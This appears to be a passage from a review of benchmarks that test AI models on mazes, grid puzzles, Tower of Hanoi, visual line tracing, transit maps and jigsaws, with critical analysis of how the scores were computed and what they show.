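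OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15. It also solved a 30×30 maze and failed a 40×40 one, with only one trial at each of these sizes. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, which is surprising for a player without a map and suggests that the mazes had few serious wrong turns. Even so, o3's results show that looping was a weakness of particular models in 2025, not of language models in general.

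Einarsson repeated the test in Icelandic with the same mazes. The largest maze Claude Sonnet 4 could solve fell from 12×12 to 8×8, and the largest for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11×11 to 8×8. The maximum fell by one size for GPT-4.1-mini and did not fall for o3, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The drop is statistically significant across all the models together, but not for any single model after correction for multiple comparisons. The coordinates and distances were the same numbers in both languages, so a skill that does not depend on language should have produced equal scores. Einarsson suspects that the models were trained on too little Icelandic.

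### A corridor with nothing to decide

Mazes mix the length of a plan with the number of choices in it. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with Sokoban levels that offer no choices. Each level is a straight corridor between 5 and 100 cells long, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B wrote up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, including reasoning, and their accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

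The model only has to work out how many moves to write, so this is mainly a test of counting, as Monti and colleagues say. Exact-match scoring makes the test strict, because one extra move counts as a failure even though the target lies against the end wall, where an extra push would change nothing. If scoring replayed the moves and ignored blocked ones, a model could pass every level by writing the corridor's direction a hundred times. Many of the failures on long corridors instead came from models repeating the same action or line of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

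GPT-5-mini did only modestly better when it described the level in a formal language and a planning program found the solution. In 320 attempts, only seven descriptions had syntax errors, but many gave the wrong corridor length, so the program correctly solved a different level from the one given. The model did worse on vertical corridors, where each cell is on its own line of text.

### Several rules at once

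Other puzzles are short but have rules that interact. *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) takes its puzzles from the video game *The Witness*. The player draws one unbroken line from a start to an exit along the edges of a grid of at most six by six cells. The line may have to pass through every dot, separate stones of different colours, touch a given number of sides of a cell or enclose a region of a given shape. A puzzle can combine several of these rules, and a line that satisfies one often breaks another.

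Six annotators with a background in computer science worked on 100 puzzles. Three people tried each puzzle, and a majority of them solved it in 98% of cases, or 94.5% on the hardest of the five levels. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the seven models, solved 15.8% of 500 puzzles, from 47.7% on the easiest level to 1.1% on the hardest. The gap is too large to be explained by the difference in scoring, although a majority of three people is a more forgiving standard than one attempt by a model.

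More than half of o4-mini's answers were not valid lines, usually because they ran through the cells instead of along their edges. A prompt that stressed the rules for drawing the line cut this error from 51% of answers to 29% and raised the score to 21.0%, so part of the problem was a misunderstanding of the task. The prompt made no difference on the hardest level. With eight tries per puzzle, o4-mini solved 35.0% of the whole set, but gained only 2.3 points on the two hardest levels.

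Kaesberg and colleagues also read 48 solutions in which a version of DeepSeek R1 had drawn a valid line but broken another rule. They found faulty logic in 36, confusion about coordinates in 26 and several steps skipped at once in 23. In 25 solutions, the model had noticed a mistake or a dead end but still gave a wrong answer. The models had less trouble with rules that a player can check immediately than with rules that depend on the finished line. All the models did better than their average on puzzles whose only rule was a ban on certain edges, but not on those that only required the line to pass through dots.

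### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most widely discussed claim about long rule-following came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size is easy to increase:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
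- **Checker Jumping**: make n red and n blue checkers in a line change places by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

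Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning tokens, replaying 25 answers at each puzzle size to check them. Without reasoning, the models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but past a certain size accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without it. This happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves, in the Tower of Hanoi. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although most were well below their limit of 64,000. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

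Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so every model was bound to score zero there. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, by repeating the same two crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few plans work.

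The correction does not explain the older models' failures on small versions of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, which is 128 for three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of this puzzle were scarce in the training data.

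Lawsen's other main objection was to the length of the answers. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, but the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut long answers short. This doesn't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 50, and an answer that merely stops early contains no wrong move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the objection by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and it still failed at around eight disks.

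Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials nearly all the programs were correct. The models could evidently reproduce the method, which is a standard textbook exercise, but they could not carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. This part of Apple's finding still holds for the models of 2025.

The case for a fundamental barrier is much weaker. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so compounding errors alone can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of five-disk towers but only 8% of eight-disk ones. Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying an algorithm in the prompt did not help. For the Tower of Hanoi, this would be expected if models already know the method but make mistakes carrying it out. For Checker Jumping, the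 supplied algorithm is a trial-and-error search, so the model still has to do nearly all the work of finding a solution.

Later tests give mixed results on the drop in reasoning effort. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw it when Gemini worked alone, but two copies taking turns kept writing at length and moved disks back and forth without finishing. In Monti and colleagues' corridor tests, reasoning grew steadily with the length of the level, even in wrong answers. On Kaesberg and colleagues' puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ used about 14,400 tokens on the easiest level and 13,100 on the hardest, while people took twelve times as long on the hardest level as on the easiest.

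## Maze images: scores, reasoning traces and token costs

In early 2025, the best models did far better than the rest on even simple questions about small mazes. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, asked models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 10×10 mazes. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini answered about 80% correctly, while the other models scored 40–50%. The questions were much easier than solving a maze, because the models received each maze as text with the route already marked and only had to count its turns or say where the exit lay relative to the start. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking both write reasoning tokens, yet did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model.

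A year later, the best models were finding whole routes from a picture. The most detailed evidence comes from MazeBench, a set of 110 maze images that Rodríguez Salgado introduced in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026). Rodríguez Salgado ran most of the tests in March 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April, shortly after their release.

### Scores on MazeBench

A program generates each maze and draws it in the style of an old video game, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Some boards also contain traps, which look different from walls but block the player in the same way. Without using tools, the model has to report whether a route exists, give the length of the shortest one and list its moves. It scores a point only if all three answers are correct. For the 31 mazes that have no route, it only has to answer that none exists.

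The tests covered 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting (the paper's count is 19), using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The table shows how many mazes of each kind GPT-5.5 solved as its reasoning effort increased.

| Kind of maze | Mazes | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty or nearly empty, with a straight route | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
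| 5×5 to 13×13, with 25% walls | 15 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 9×9, with 0–45% walls | 15 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Pairs with and without traps | 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| No route exists | 14 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Pairs with and without a border wall | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Large, with dense walls, traps and borders | 16 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| The same layout in four colour schemes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **15** | **92** | **96** |

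Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved every maze with a straight route but only seven of the other 92. This is roughly what the theory of single passes predicts, since a straight route involves no choices. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures without reasoning entirely to planning, because the models can evidently see the board. But success on an empty board doesn't show whether a model can see walls. Better evidence for the planning explanation is that GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of the 15 boards with 25% walls without reasoning but all 15 with low-effort reasoning, so the images contained enough information and the model needed written steps to use it.

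GPT-5.4 improved similarly, from 12 to 85 and then 91 mazes. Both models made nearly all of their gains at the first step up from no reasoning. GPT-5.5's further rise from 92 to 96 could be chance, since there were only 100 mazes, and the model solved two fewer mazes in one group.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79 of the 100 mazes. Anthropic's models at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, each solved between 2 and 6, with or without reasoning. Opus 4.7 solved 31 at low effort and 29 at medium. However, 28 of the mazes have no route, so a program that always answered "no route" would score 28, which is more than any model scored with its reasoning switched off and nearly as many as Opus 4.7.

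The models instead tended to claim that blocked mazes were open. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so for 25 of the 28 blocked mazes. Establishing that no route exists takes more steps than finding one, because a model has to explore every cell it can reach from the start instead of stopping at the goal. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 made far fewer of these errors. The paper reports six, but GPT-5.4 was right about whether a route exists in 95 of the 100 mazes, so it can't have made more than five. GPT-5.5 was right in 99 at both low and medium effort.

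The remaining group consists of ten 20×20 mazes, which do not count towards the 100. GPT-5.5 solved four of them at medium effort, and three of those four had no route. Its answers to the seven open mazes were as follows:

| Shortest route | GPT-5.5's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 28 moves | correct length, moves rejected |
| 30 moves | correct length, moves rejected |
| 32 moves | ran out of tokens |
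| 37 moves | solved |
| 40 moves | ran out of tokens |
| 41 moves | "no route" |
| 42 moves | correct length, moves rejected |

The three rejected answers are odd because a model is unlikely to get the exact length of a 42-move route without finding one. It may have made a mistake when writing out the moves, but the scoring could also be wrong. MazeBench stores at most 50 shortest routes per maze and accepts no others, yet even an empty 5×5 board has 70 between opposite corners. A 20×20 board can have 2⁶, or 64, if there are six separate places where the player can pass an obstacle on either side without adding moves. Replaying the moves would show whether the rejected routes were valid. If they were, GPT-5.5 solved seven of the ten mazes, not four.

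The same limit may have lowered GPT-5.5's score on the main set. At medium effort, all four of its failures were in the two groups that vary board size and wall density, which include fairly open boards with many equally short routes. It solved all 16 of the large, dense mazes, which should have been harder.

Newer models do well on maze images too. The November 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues did not require the shortest route. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the top score, which was nearly perfect, and GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% of the mazes in a single reply.

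### What a solved maze costs

Rodríguez Salgado also compares models by tokens per solved maze, which is the total reasoning and answer tokens a model wrote for all 100 mazes, divided by the number of mazes it solved. The last column of this table shows the same total divided by 100.

| Model and effort | Solved | Tokens per solved maze | Tokens per maze attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, none | 15 | 668 | 100 |
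| GPT-5.5, low | 92 | 1,096 | 1,010 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 96 | 2,172 | 2,090 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 91 | 2,913 | 2,650 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 79 | 9,250 | 7,310 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 53 | 15,171 | 8,040 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low | 31 | 13,189 | 4,090 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 4 | 22,818 | 910 |

Tokens per solved maze depends on both how many tokens a model uses and how often it is right. Opus 4.6 has the worst figure in the table because it solved only four mazes, though it used fewer tokens per attempt than GPT-5.5 did at low effort. Gemini 3 Flash used about 14 times as many tokens per solved maze as GPT-5.5 at low effort, but only eight times as many per attempt.

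A written search of a maze could plausibly take about 1,000 tokens. A 9×9 board has 81 cells, so that is about a dozen tokens per cell, enough to copy out the board, explore it once and write the answer.

The Gemini scores may be too low. Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 7,861 reasoning tokens per maze, close to the 8,192-token output limit that stopped GPT-5.5 on two of the 20×20 mazes. If the same limit applied to Gemini's hidden reasoning, many of its attempts must have ended before it could answer, and its total of 53 solved mazes reflects the limit as much as the model's ability.

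### Copying the board into text

Claude's visible reasoning gives some idea of what it uses tokens for. On an 8×8 maze, Opus 4.6 first wrote out the board row by row, labelling each cell as open or wall. It then tried a path, ran into a wall, tried another, counted the moves and settled on the shortest route it had found. The search method was sensible, but Opus had copied the board as a 10×10 grid with walls in the wrong places. It also read a 5×5 board as 7×7 and a 9×9 board as 11×11. The 9×9 maze had no route, but Opus described a 14-move one that ran through walls.

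In all three examples the count is too high by exactly two, so the errors look systematic. They are failures of grid indexing, which more searching can't correct. This would explain why reasoning tokens didn't help the Claude models that misread the board. Sonnet 4.6 even dropped from six solved mazes to two when it reasoned at low effort.

Rodríguez Salgado tested this explanation by giving two Claude models the same 100 mazes as correct text grids. At low effort, Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes, up from 31 with images, and its tokens per solved maze fell from 13,189 to 2,285. Sonnet 4.6 solved 80, up from two with images at the same effort. The paper instead compares the 80 with six, which is Sonnet's image score without reasoning. With text grids, Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with images, so Claude's weakness was mostly in reading the image.

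A text grid would not have helped this much a year or so earlier, judging by the low scores in Li and colleagues' tests. Some of their grids may have been faulty, though. The Claude models of 2026 seem much better at reading text grids. MazeBench has no text-grid results for the OpenAI or Google models, so it is unclear how much of their remaining error comes from misreading.

In another experiment, the prompt told the models not to copy the maze into a grid or search it step by step, but to trace the path by eye as a person would. Sonnet 4.6 began listing the walls row by row anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one, a difference too small to interpret. Its reasoning is hidden, so it is unclear whether it followed the instruction.

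### Serial search in people and in models

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models turn the picture into text and search the text by brute force rather than planning visually, whereas a person sees the route through even a 20×20 maze within seconds. The evidence is that scores rise with the amount of reasoning and fall when the search exceeds the token limit, and that the number of tokens per solved maze varies widely between models.

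Psychologists have found, however, that people also trace paths step by step. *Cognitive programs* summarizes an experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues in which people had to decide quickly whether two Xs lay on the same curve. The further apart the Xs were along the curve, the longer people took to say yes. They seemed to follow the curve in their minds at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* relates such results to attention spreading gradually along an object, while neurons that respond to its parts become more active little by little.

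How a maze looks also affects how quickly people solve it. In an experiment in *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*, observers judged whether a path joined two opposite corners, and they answered faster when the paths were thinner. This suggests that people don't take in the whole route at a glance.

If a 20×20 maze fills 20 degrees of a person's view, about the width of a sheet of paper at arm's length, each cell is one degree wide. Tracing a 42-move route would then take roughly one second at the speed that Jolicoeur and colleagues measured. A maze would take longer than their simple, well-separated curves because it has junctions, dead ends and closely packed walls. "Within seconds" may therefore be right, but Rodríguez Salgado did not time anyone. In *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions*, participants had 3.25 seconds to study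 each maze, which had only two or four routes to the goal.

If people take longer to trace longer routes, the same pattern in a model can't show that it is doing something other than visual planning. Route length also poorly predicts where GPT-5.5 failed. The model ran out of tokens on a maze with a 32-move solution but solved one with 37 moves, which suggests that the number of dead ends mattered more. Dead ends would also slow a person down.

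The collapse in scores without reasoning tokens is better evidence for Rodríguez Salgado's view, because it shows that even GPT-5.5 depends on written steps, though not what those steps contain. A model still has the image as input while it writes, so it could in principle write "right as far as the wall, then down" and follow the corridor in the image without copying the grid. The paper's examples of copying all come from Claude models, most of which failed almost every maze. OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning, so the claim that their models work in the same way is a reasonable guess.

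Token counts could help to test whether a model copies the board or traces the route in the image. A model that copies the board has to write something for every cell, so a large empty board should take more tokens than a small one with a route of the same length. If the model traces the route instead, both boards should take about the same number. MazeBench contains boards that would allow this comparison, but the paper gives only totals over all 100 mazes. For now, the results support a narrower conclusion than Rodríguez Salgado's: you can't tell from a high score how a model found the route.

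### Tangled lines and drawn mazes

Pictures without regular cells are a further test because a model can't easily copy them into rows and columns. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in children's books, collected mostly by searching the web for similar images. One of its four categories, visual tracking, mostly involves following a line or path. Sixteen adults answered all the questions, and each model answered them several times with its reasoning set to maximum.

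| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 7.4% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Metro map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 13.9% |

The maze scores overstate the models' ability. According to Rodríguez Salgado, the questions ask which of several entrances leads to the exit, so a model can get some right by guessing. Kimi-VL-A3B beat GPT-5.2 on the mazes with 23.3%, although it is a much smaller model and had the lowest overall score on BabyVision. Most of the models were probably guessing. The percentages also imply a set of only about 20 mazes, so a single maze is worth five percentage points.

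GPT-5.2 scored 15% here. Two months later, GPT-5.4 solved 91 of the 100 mazes in MazeBench at medium effort, even though it had to write out every move. GPT-5.4 is a newer model, but it also had easier pictures, with square cells of equal size. The gap in scores fits the idea that high scores on grid mazes depend on turning the board into text. A direct test would give one model the same maze twice, once on a grid and once redrawn with curved corridors.

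Chen and colleagues describe a typical mistake by Gemini 3 Pro. The picture shows three pieces of rubbish, each joined to a coloured bin by a winding line, and the lines cross. Gemini described the line from a plastic cup as running left, down, along the bottom and up to the green bin. The cup's line led to the blue bin, but Gemini had switched to another line at a crossing. They argue that models turn a continuous curve into a list of directions and keep no lasting record of which curve they are on, so they must choose between branches at each crossing. Jolicoeur and colleagues used curves without crossings, but the adults in BabyVision handled crossings almost perfectly.

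The explanation is plausible for that example, but Gemini's 83.3% on the lines observation task shows that it can often follow a curve through crossings. Its much lower score on connecting lines suggests that other features of the picture matter too, perhaps the number of lines or how close together they are. Chen and colleagues also asked image generators of the time to trace the route, but these solved none of the mazes.

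Visual tracking was still difficult for some newer models in December 2026. In *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, four models from Chinese developers (Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) averaged 40.0% on BabyVision's tracking questions. That is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 43.4% in January and well above the 22.1% that the best open model scored then, but adults score 94.6%. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score is probably higher.

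Enlarging the images and letting the models zoom in raised the average to 50.7%, although tracking remained the weakest of the four categories. This suggests that part of the difficulty is how finely the encoder samples the picture. The AllSpark Team examined this in Qwen3.8, whose encoder produces one visual token for each square of 32×32 pixels. They placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens long and asked the model to count them. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and never when there were more. Yet a simple classifier could recover the correct number from the visual tokens every time, so the language model had received the information but could not use it.

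This kind of crowding probably does not explain the failures on MazeBench. Even on the 20×20 boards, each cell is about 51 pixels wide, which would be wider than the area one token covers in Qwen3.8. Crowding is more likely to matter in drawings with thin lines close together, where a larger image should help.

### Routes on transit maps

Transit maps combine tangled lines with route planning. *ReasonMap* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008 questions about how to get from one station to another on maps of 30 cities. The maps average about 5,800 by 5,400 pixels. An answer is correct if the lines exist, the stations are on them and the changes of train connect, even if the route is not the quickest.

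The 16 models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 63% on questions that require only the route and 59% on longer questions that also require details about the stops in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46% and 30%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 27% and 24%. Harder maps and questions count for more in these scores.

GPT-4o scored 41% on the shorter questions, averaging only 34 tokens per answer. This is far better than the models in MazeBench did on real mazes without reasoning. One likely reason is that 181 of the 312 test questions need no change of train, so the model only has to name one line and copy the two stations. Another is that models learned some of these networks in training. When Feng and colleagues removed the map, one of ByteDance's Doubao reasoning models still scored 22%, down from 43%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 16%, down from 27%. Scores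 on famous cities therefore overstate how well a model reads a map, a problem that randomly generated mazes avoid.

Reasoning was associated with higher scores among the commercial models, where o3 wrote an average of 1,236 tokens per short question, but with lower scores among the open models. Kimi-VL, an open model, scored 13% in its ordinary version and 5% in its reasoning version. Feng and colleagues found that the open reasoning models often identified the right line, checked it again and then changed to a wrong one. In one example, Kimi-VL correctly placed the station Augustins on Line 18 but answered Line 14 after rechecking. The open models were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which Feng and colleagues consider sufficient, though the limit may have cut off some of the longer attempts.

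Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did not benefit from extra reasoning on MazeBench's images either. Checking an answer against the picture can correct an error only if the second reading is more reliable than the first. Feng and colleagues report that commercial models more often recovered from a misreading while reasoning, but still confused lines that had similar colours or ran side by side, and even o3 mistook Line 9 for Line 16.

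## Jigsaws and the assembly of shapes

The pieces of a jigsaw start out of place, unlike the parts of a maze, and two pieces that belong together may be at opposite ends of the image. To join them, a model has to check whether their edges match and whether the picture continues across the cut. It also has to make all the placements fit together, because a join that looks right can leave no place for another piece.

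The number of joins to consider grows quickly with the number of pieces. Sixteen pieces allow 480 ways of putting one piece beside or below another, and only 24 of them are correct. With 64 pieces there are 8,064, of which 112 are correct.

### Straight cuts and interlocking pieces

Most jigsaw tests for models cut a photograph into plain rectangles. If the top row of a 3×3 landscape is cloudless sky, its three pieces can go in any of six orders that look the same, but the stored answer contains only one. Someone who solves the rest perfectly and guesses the order of the sky will match the stored answer one time in six, and will have 78% of the pieces marked correct on average.

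In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity with interlocking pieces. They cut each of 23,742 photographs into 4×4, 8×8, 12×12 and 16×16 grids, which gave about 95,000 puzzles. Where two pieces meet, one of them, chosen at random, has a semicircular tab and the other has a matching hollow, called a blank. The puzzle's outer edges are straight. The model is shown all the pieces on one sheet, numbered and in random order but not rotated, and has to give the row and column of each piece in a single reply, without tools.

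The researchers say that every puzzle has exactly one solution, and that a program confirmed this using only the edge types. That can't be quite right, because all the tabs have the same shape. Each of an inner piece's four sides is either a tab or a blank, which makes 16 kinds of piece, and a 16×16 puzzle has 196 inner pieces, so many must be of the same kind. Two pieces of plain sky with the same tabs and blanks could still be swapped unnoticed, although this should happen much less often than with rectangular pieces.

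### What the models do with edges and pictures

The main score is piece accuracy, the share of pieces in the correct position. The table shows it for 250 puzzles of each size. The last two models listed were trained on 6,500 of these jigsaws, while the others had no special training.

| Model or strategy | 4×4 | 8×8 | 12×12 | 16×16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.7% | 4.4% | 0.7% | – |
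| Grok-4.2, with reasoning | 12.0% | 1.7% | 0.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | – |
| Grok-4.2, without reasoning | 6.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | – |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% | – |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 97.8% | 33.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 97.3% | 27.3% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| *Random placement* | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
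| *Straight sides only* | 56.3% | 14.1% | 6.3% | 3.5% |

The last row is calculated for a player who looks only at the straight sides and guesses the rest. Because the pieces keep their orientation, a piece with a straight top and a straight left side must be the top left corner. This player gets all four corners right and, by luck, an average of one other piece on each side of the border and one inner piece. The average total is therefore nine correct pieces at any puzzle size.

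Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.5 beats random placement. But Grok-4.2 with reasoning scored nearly twice the random level on 4×4 puzzles, and luck would shift an average over 250 puzzles by only about 0.4 points. The straight-sides player is a more useful comparison. The prompt told the models that corner pieces have two straight sides and other border pieces have one, yet every untrained model except GPT-5.5 scored far below this player. These models seem to have failed at reading the pieces, the step before fitting them together.

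GPT-5.5 solved 26.4% of the 4×4 puzzles completely. Someone using only the pieces' straight sides would solve about one in 400, so the model can match pieces at least sometimes. On the puzzles it did not fully solve, its average piece accuracy was about 59%, close to what the straight sides alone would give.

Two other scores measure the joins between pieces. Adjacency accuracy is the share of true neighbouring pairs that are also neighbours in the answer, and shape compatibility is the share of joins in the answer where a tab meets a blank. GPT-5.5 scored 54% and 71% on these, compared with 20% and 31% for random placement. But the straight-sides player would average about 53% and 68%, so neither score shows that GPT-5.5 did much to match tabs with blanks.

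To separate shape from picture content, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the same 4×4 puzzles with straight cuts. Its piece accuracy fell from 69.7% to 23.9%, and they conclude that it relies mostly on the tabs and blanks. But straight cuts also make it impossible to identify border pieces by their flat sides, because every side of every piece is now straight. The drop therefore shows that GPT-5.5 needs shape information, but that information could largely be which sides lie on the border.

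The remaining 23.9% comes from the picture alone and is nearly four times the random level. But adjacency accuracy was 26%, not far above the 20% from random placement. If GPT-5.5 had matched the picture across the cuts, the correct pieces should have formed connected groups. It more likely placed each piece by what it shows, with sky at the top and ground at the bottom.

The trained models showed the opposite pattern. On pieces without tabs, Qwen's piece accuracy fell to 10% and Gemma's to 14%, but their adjacency accuracy was 31% and 35%. They may have recognised some neighbouring pieces without knowing where in the frame to put them. They had also trained only on interlocking pieces, so rectangular pieces were unfamiliar. *JigShape*'s conclusion that these models largely ignore the picture seems too strong.

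### Larger jigsaws

On 8×8 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored lower than a solver would by using only the pieces' straight sides, so it was no longer using even those reliably. When the researchers gave it the positions of all 28 border pieces, it placed only 3.8% of the other 36 correctly, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing.

Image resolution does not seem to be the main problem, because the performance of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 collapses at about the same rate as the puzzles grow, even though Gemma 3 may have far fewer visual tokens per piece. The sheets grow with the number of pieces, so each piece is about 180 to 205 pixels wide in every puzzle. At full size, this gives Qwen3-VL more than 30 visual tokens per piece even in the largest puzzles. If Gemma 3 takes the sheet as a single image, it has 256 tokens in total, or 16 per piece at 4×4 and only one at 16×16.

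Li, Yang and colleagues blame the architecture of current models, because a second training run that gave more weight to large puzzles produced worse scores at every size. But that run cut Qwen's accuracy on 4×4 puzzles from 97% to 56%, so the training itself may have gone wrong. The first run included 3,000 puzzles of 4×4 pieces but only 500 of 16×16, which are much harder. Programs written specifically for jigsaws have assembled thousands of pieces by comparing edges, so computers can make the comparisons.

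*JigShape* dates from July 2026. It has no human scores, no Gemini models and none of the models that came out that autumn.

### Four pieces of a photograph

*Jigsaw-Puzzles* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, gives a better idea of which part of a jigsaw is difficult. It turns 1,100 photographs into five kinds of question, two of them in easy and hard versions. It uses rectangular pieces but excludes photographs that allow several valid arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 24 models tested. Three people answered the questions for 220 of the photographs.

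| Question | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of four patches fills the hole? (easy / hard) | 25% / 25% | 99.9% / 97.2% | 99.6% / 100% |
| Which hole does this patch fill? (two holes / four holes) | 50% / 25% | 78.8% / 61.1% | 95.5% / 91.4% |
| How do these two patches relate? | 33.3% | 59.4% | 93.2% |
| Which patch has someone turned or mirrored, if any? | 28.1% | 70.0% | 97.3% |
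| Which of four orders restores the picture? | 25% | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| **Overall** | **30.2%** | **77.1%** | **96.4%** |

Gemini was nearly perfect at choosing a patch that suits the scene. A model can often do this by recognising the objects and colours, without comparing edges. Gemini did much worse when asked whether two patches were side by side, one above the other or not touching, which is the judgement a jigsaw depends on.

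The answer options make the questions about restoring the picture easier, so Gemini's 73.6% on them is not a clear exception. When Gemini had to write the order of the four pieces itself, its accuracy on the subset fell from 70.9% to 30.0%, while people still got 94.1% right. There are 24 possible orders, and the three wrong options are chosen at random from the other 23. A player who is sure where only one piece goes can usually reject some of the options and will choose correctly 71% of the time, but would write the correct order only 17% of the time. Gemini's score is therefore compatible with placing one or two pieces and rejecting the options that don't match.

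Lyu and colleagues describe one such case. Gemini first arrived at an order that was not among the options, then looked again and corrected itself. It could not have caught the error this way in a jigsaw without options.

### Turning and joining solid shapes

A photograph always has content that a model can guess from, whereas *PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) uses plain computer-generated solids, built from stacked layers with right-angled outlines. The model must pick which of four pictures shows the solid after a turn, the solid from above, or the part that would complete it to a cube. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) has 559 questions based on psychological tests, of ten kinds that include rotating, folding and combining shapes. *LEGO-Puzzles* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 questions about toy bricks based on building instructions, such as where the next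 brick goes and which stage of the build does not belong.

| Test | Chance | Best model | Score | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PureSpace, easy | 25% | GPT-5 | 38.6% | 97.1% |
| PureSpace, hard | 25% | GPT-4o | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| Spatial-DISE | 24.8% | Doubao-1.5-thinking | 42.0% | 76.8% |
| LEGO-Puzzles | 27.5% | GPT-5 | 72.0% | 93.6% |

The human scores for PureSpace and LEGO-Puzzles come from small subsets, and all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

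GPT-4o did better on PureSpace's hard questions than on its easy ones. For views from above, it got 57% of the hard questions right and 36% of the easy ones. The wrong options may explain this. In the easy version, they show unrelated solids. In the hard version, each shows the correct solid with one corner moved, so the correct picture differs from each wrong one by one change, while two wrong pictures usually differ by two. A model could find the answer by choosing the option most like the others, without looking at the original solid. If so, even the 44.5% score overstates what the models can do with shapes.

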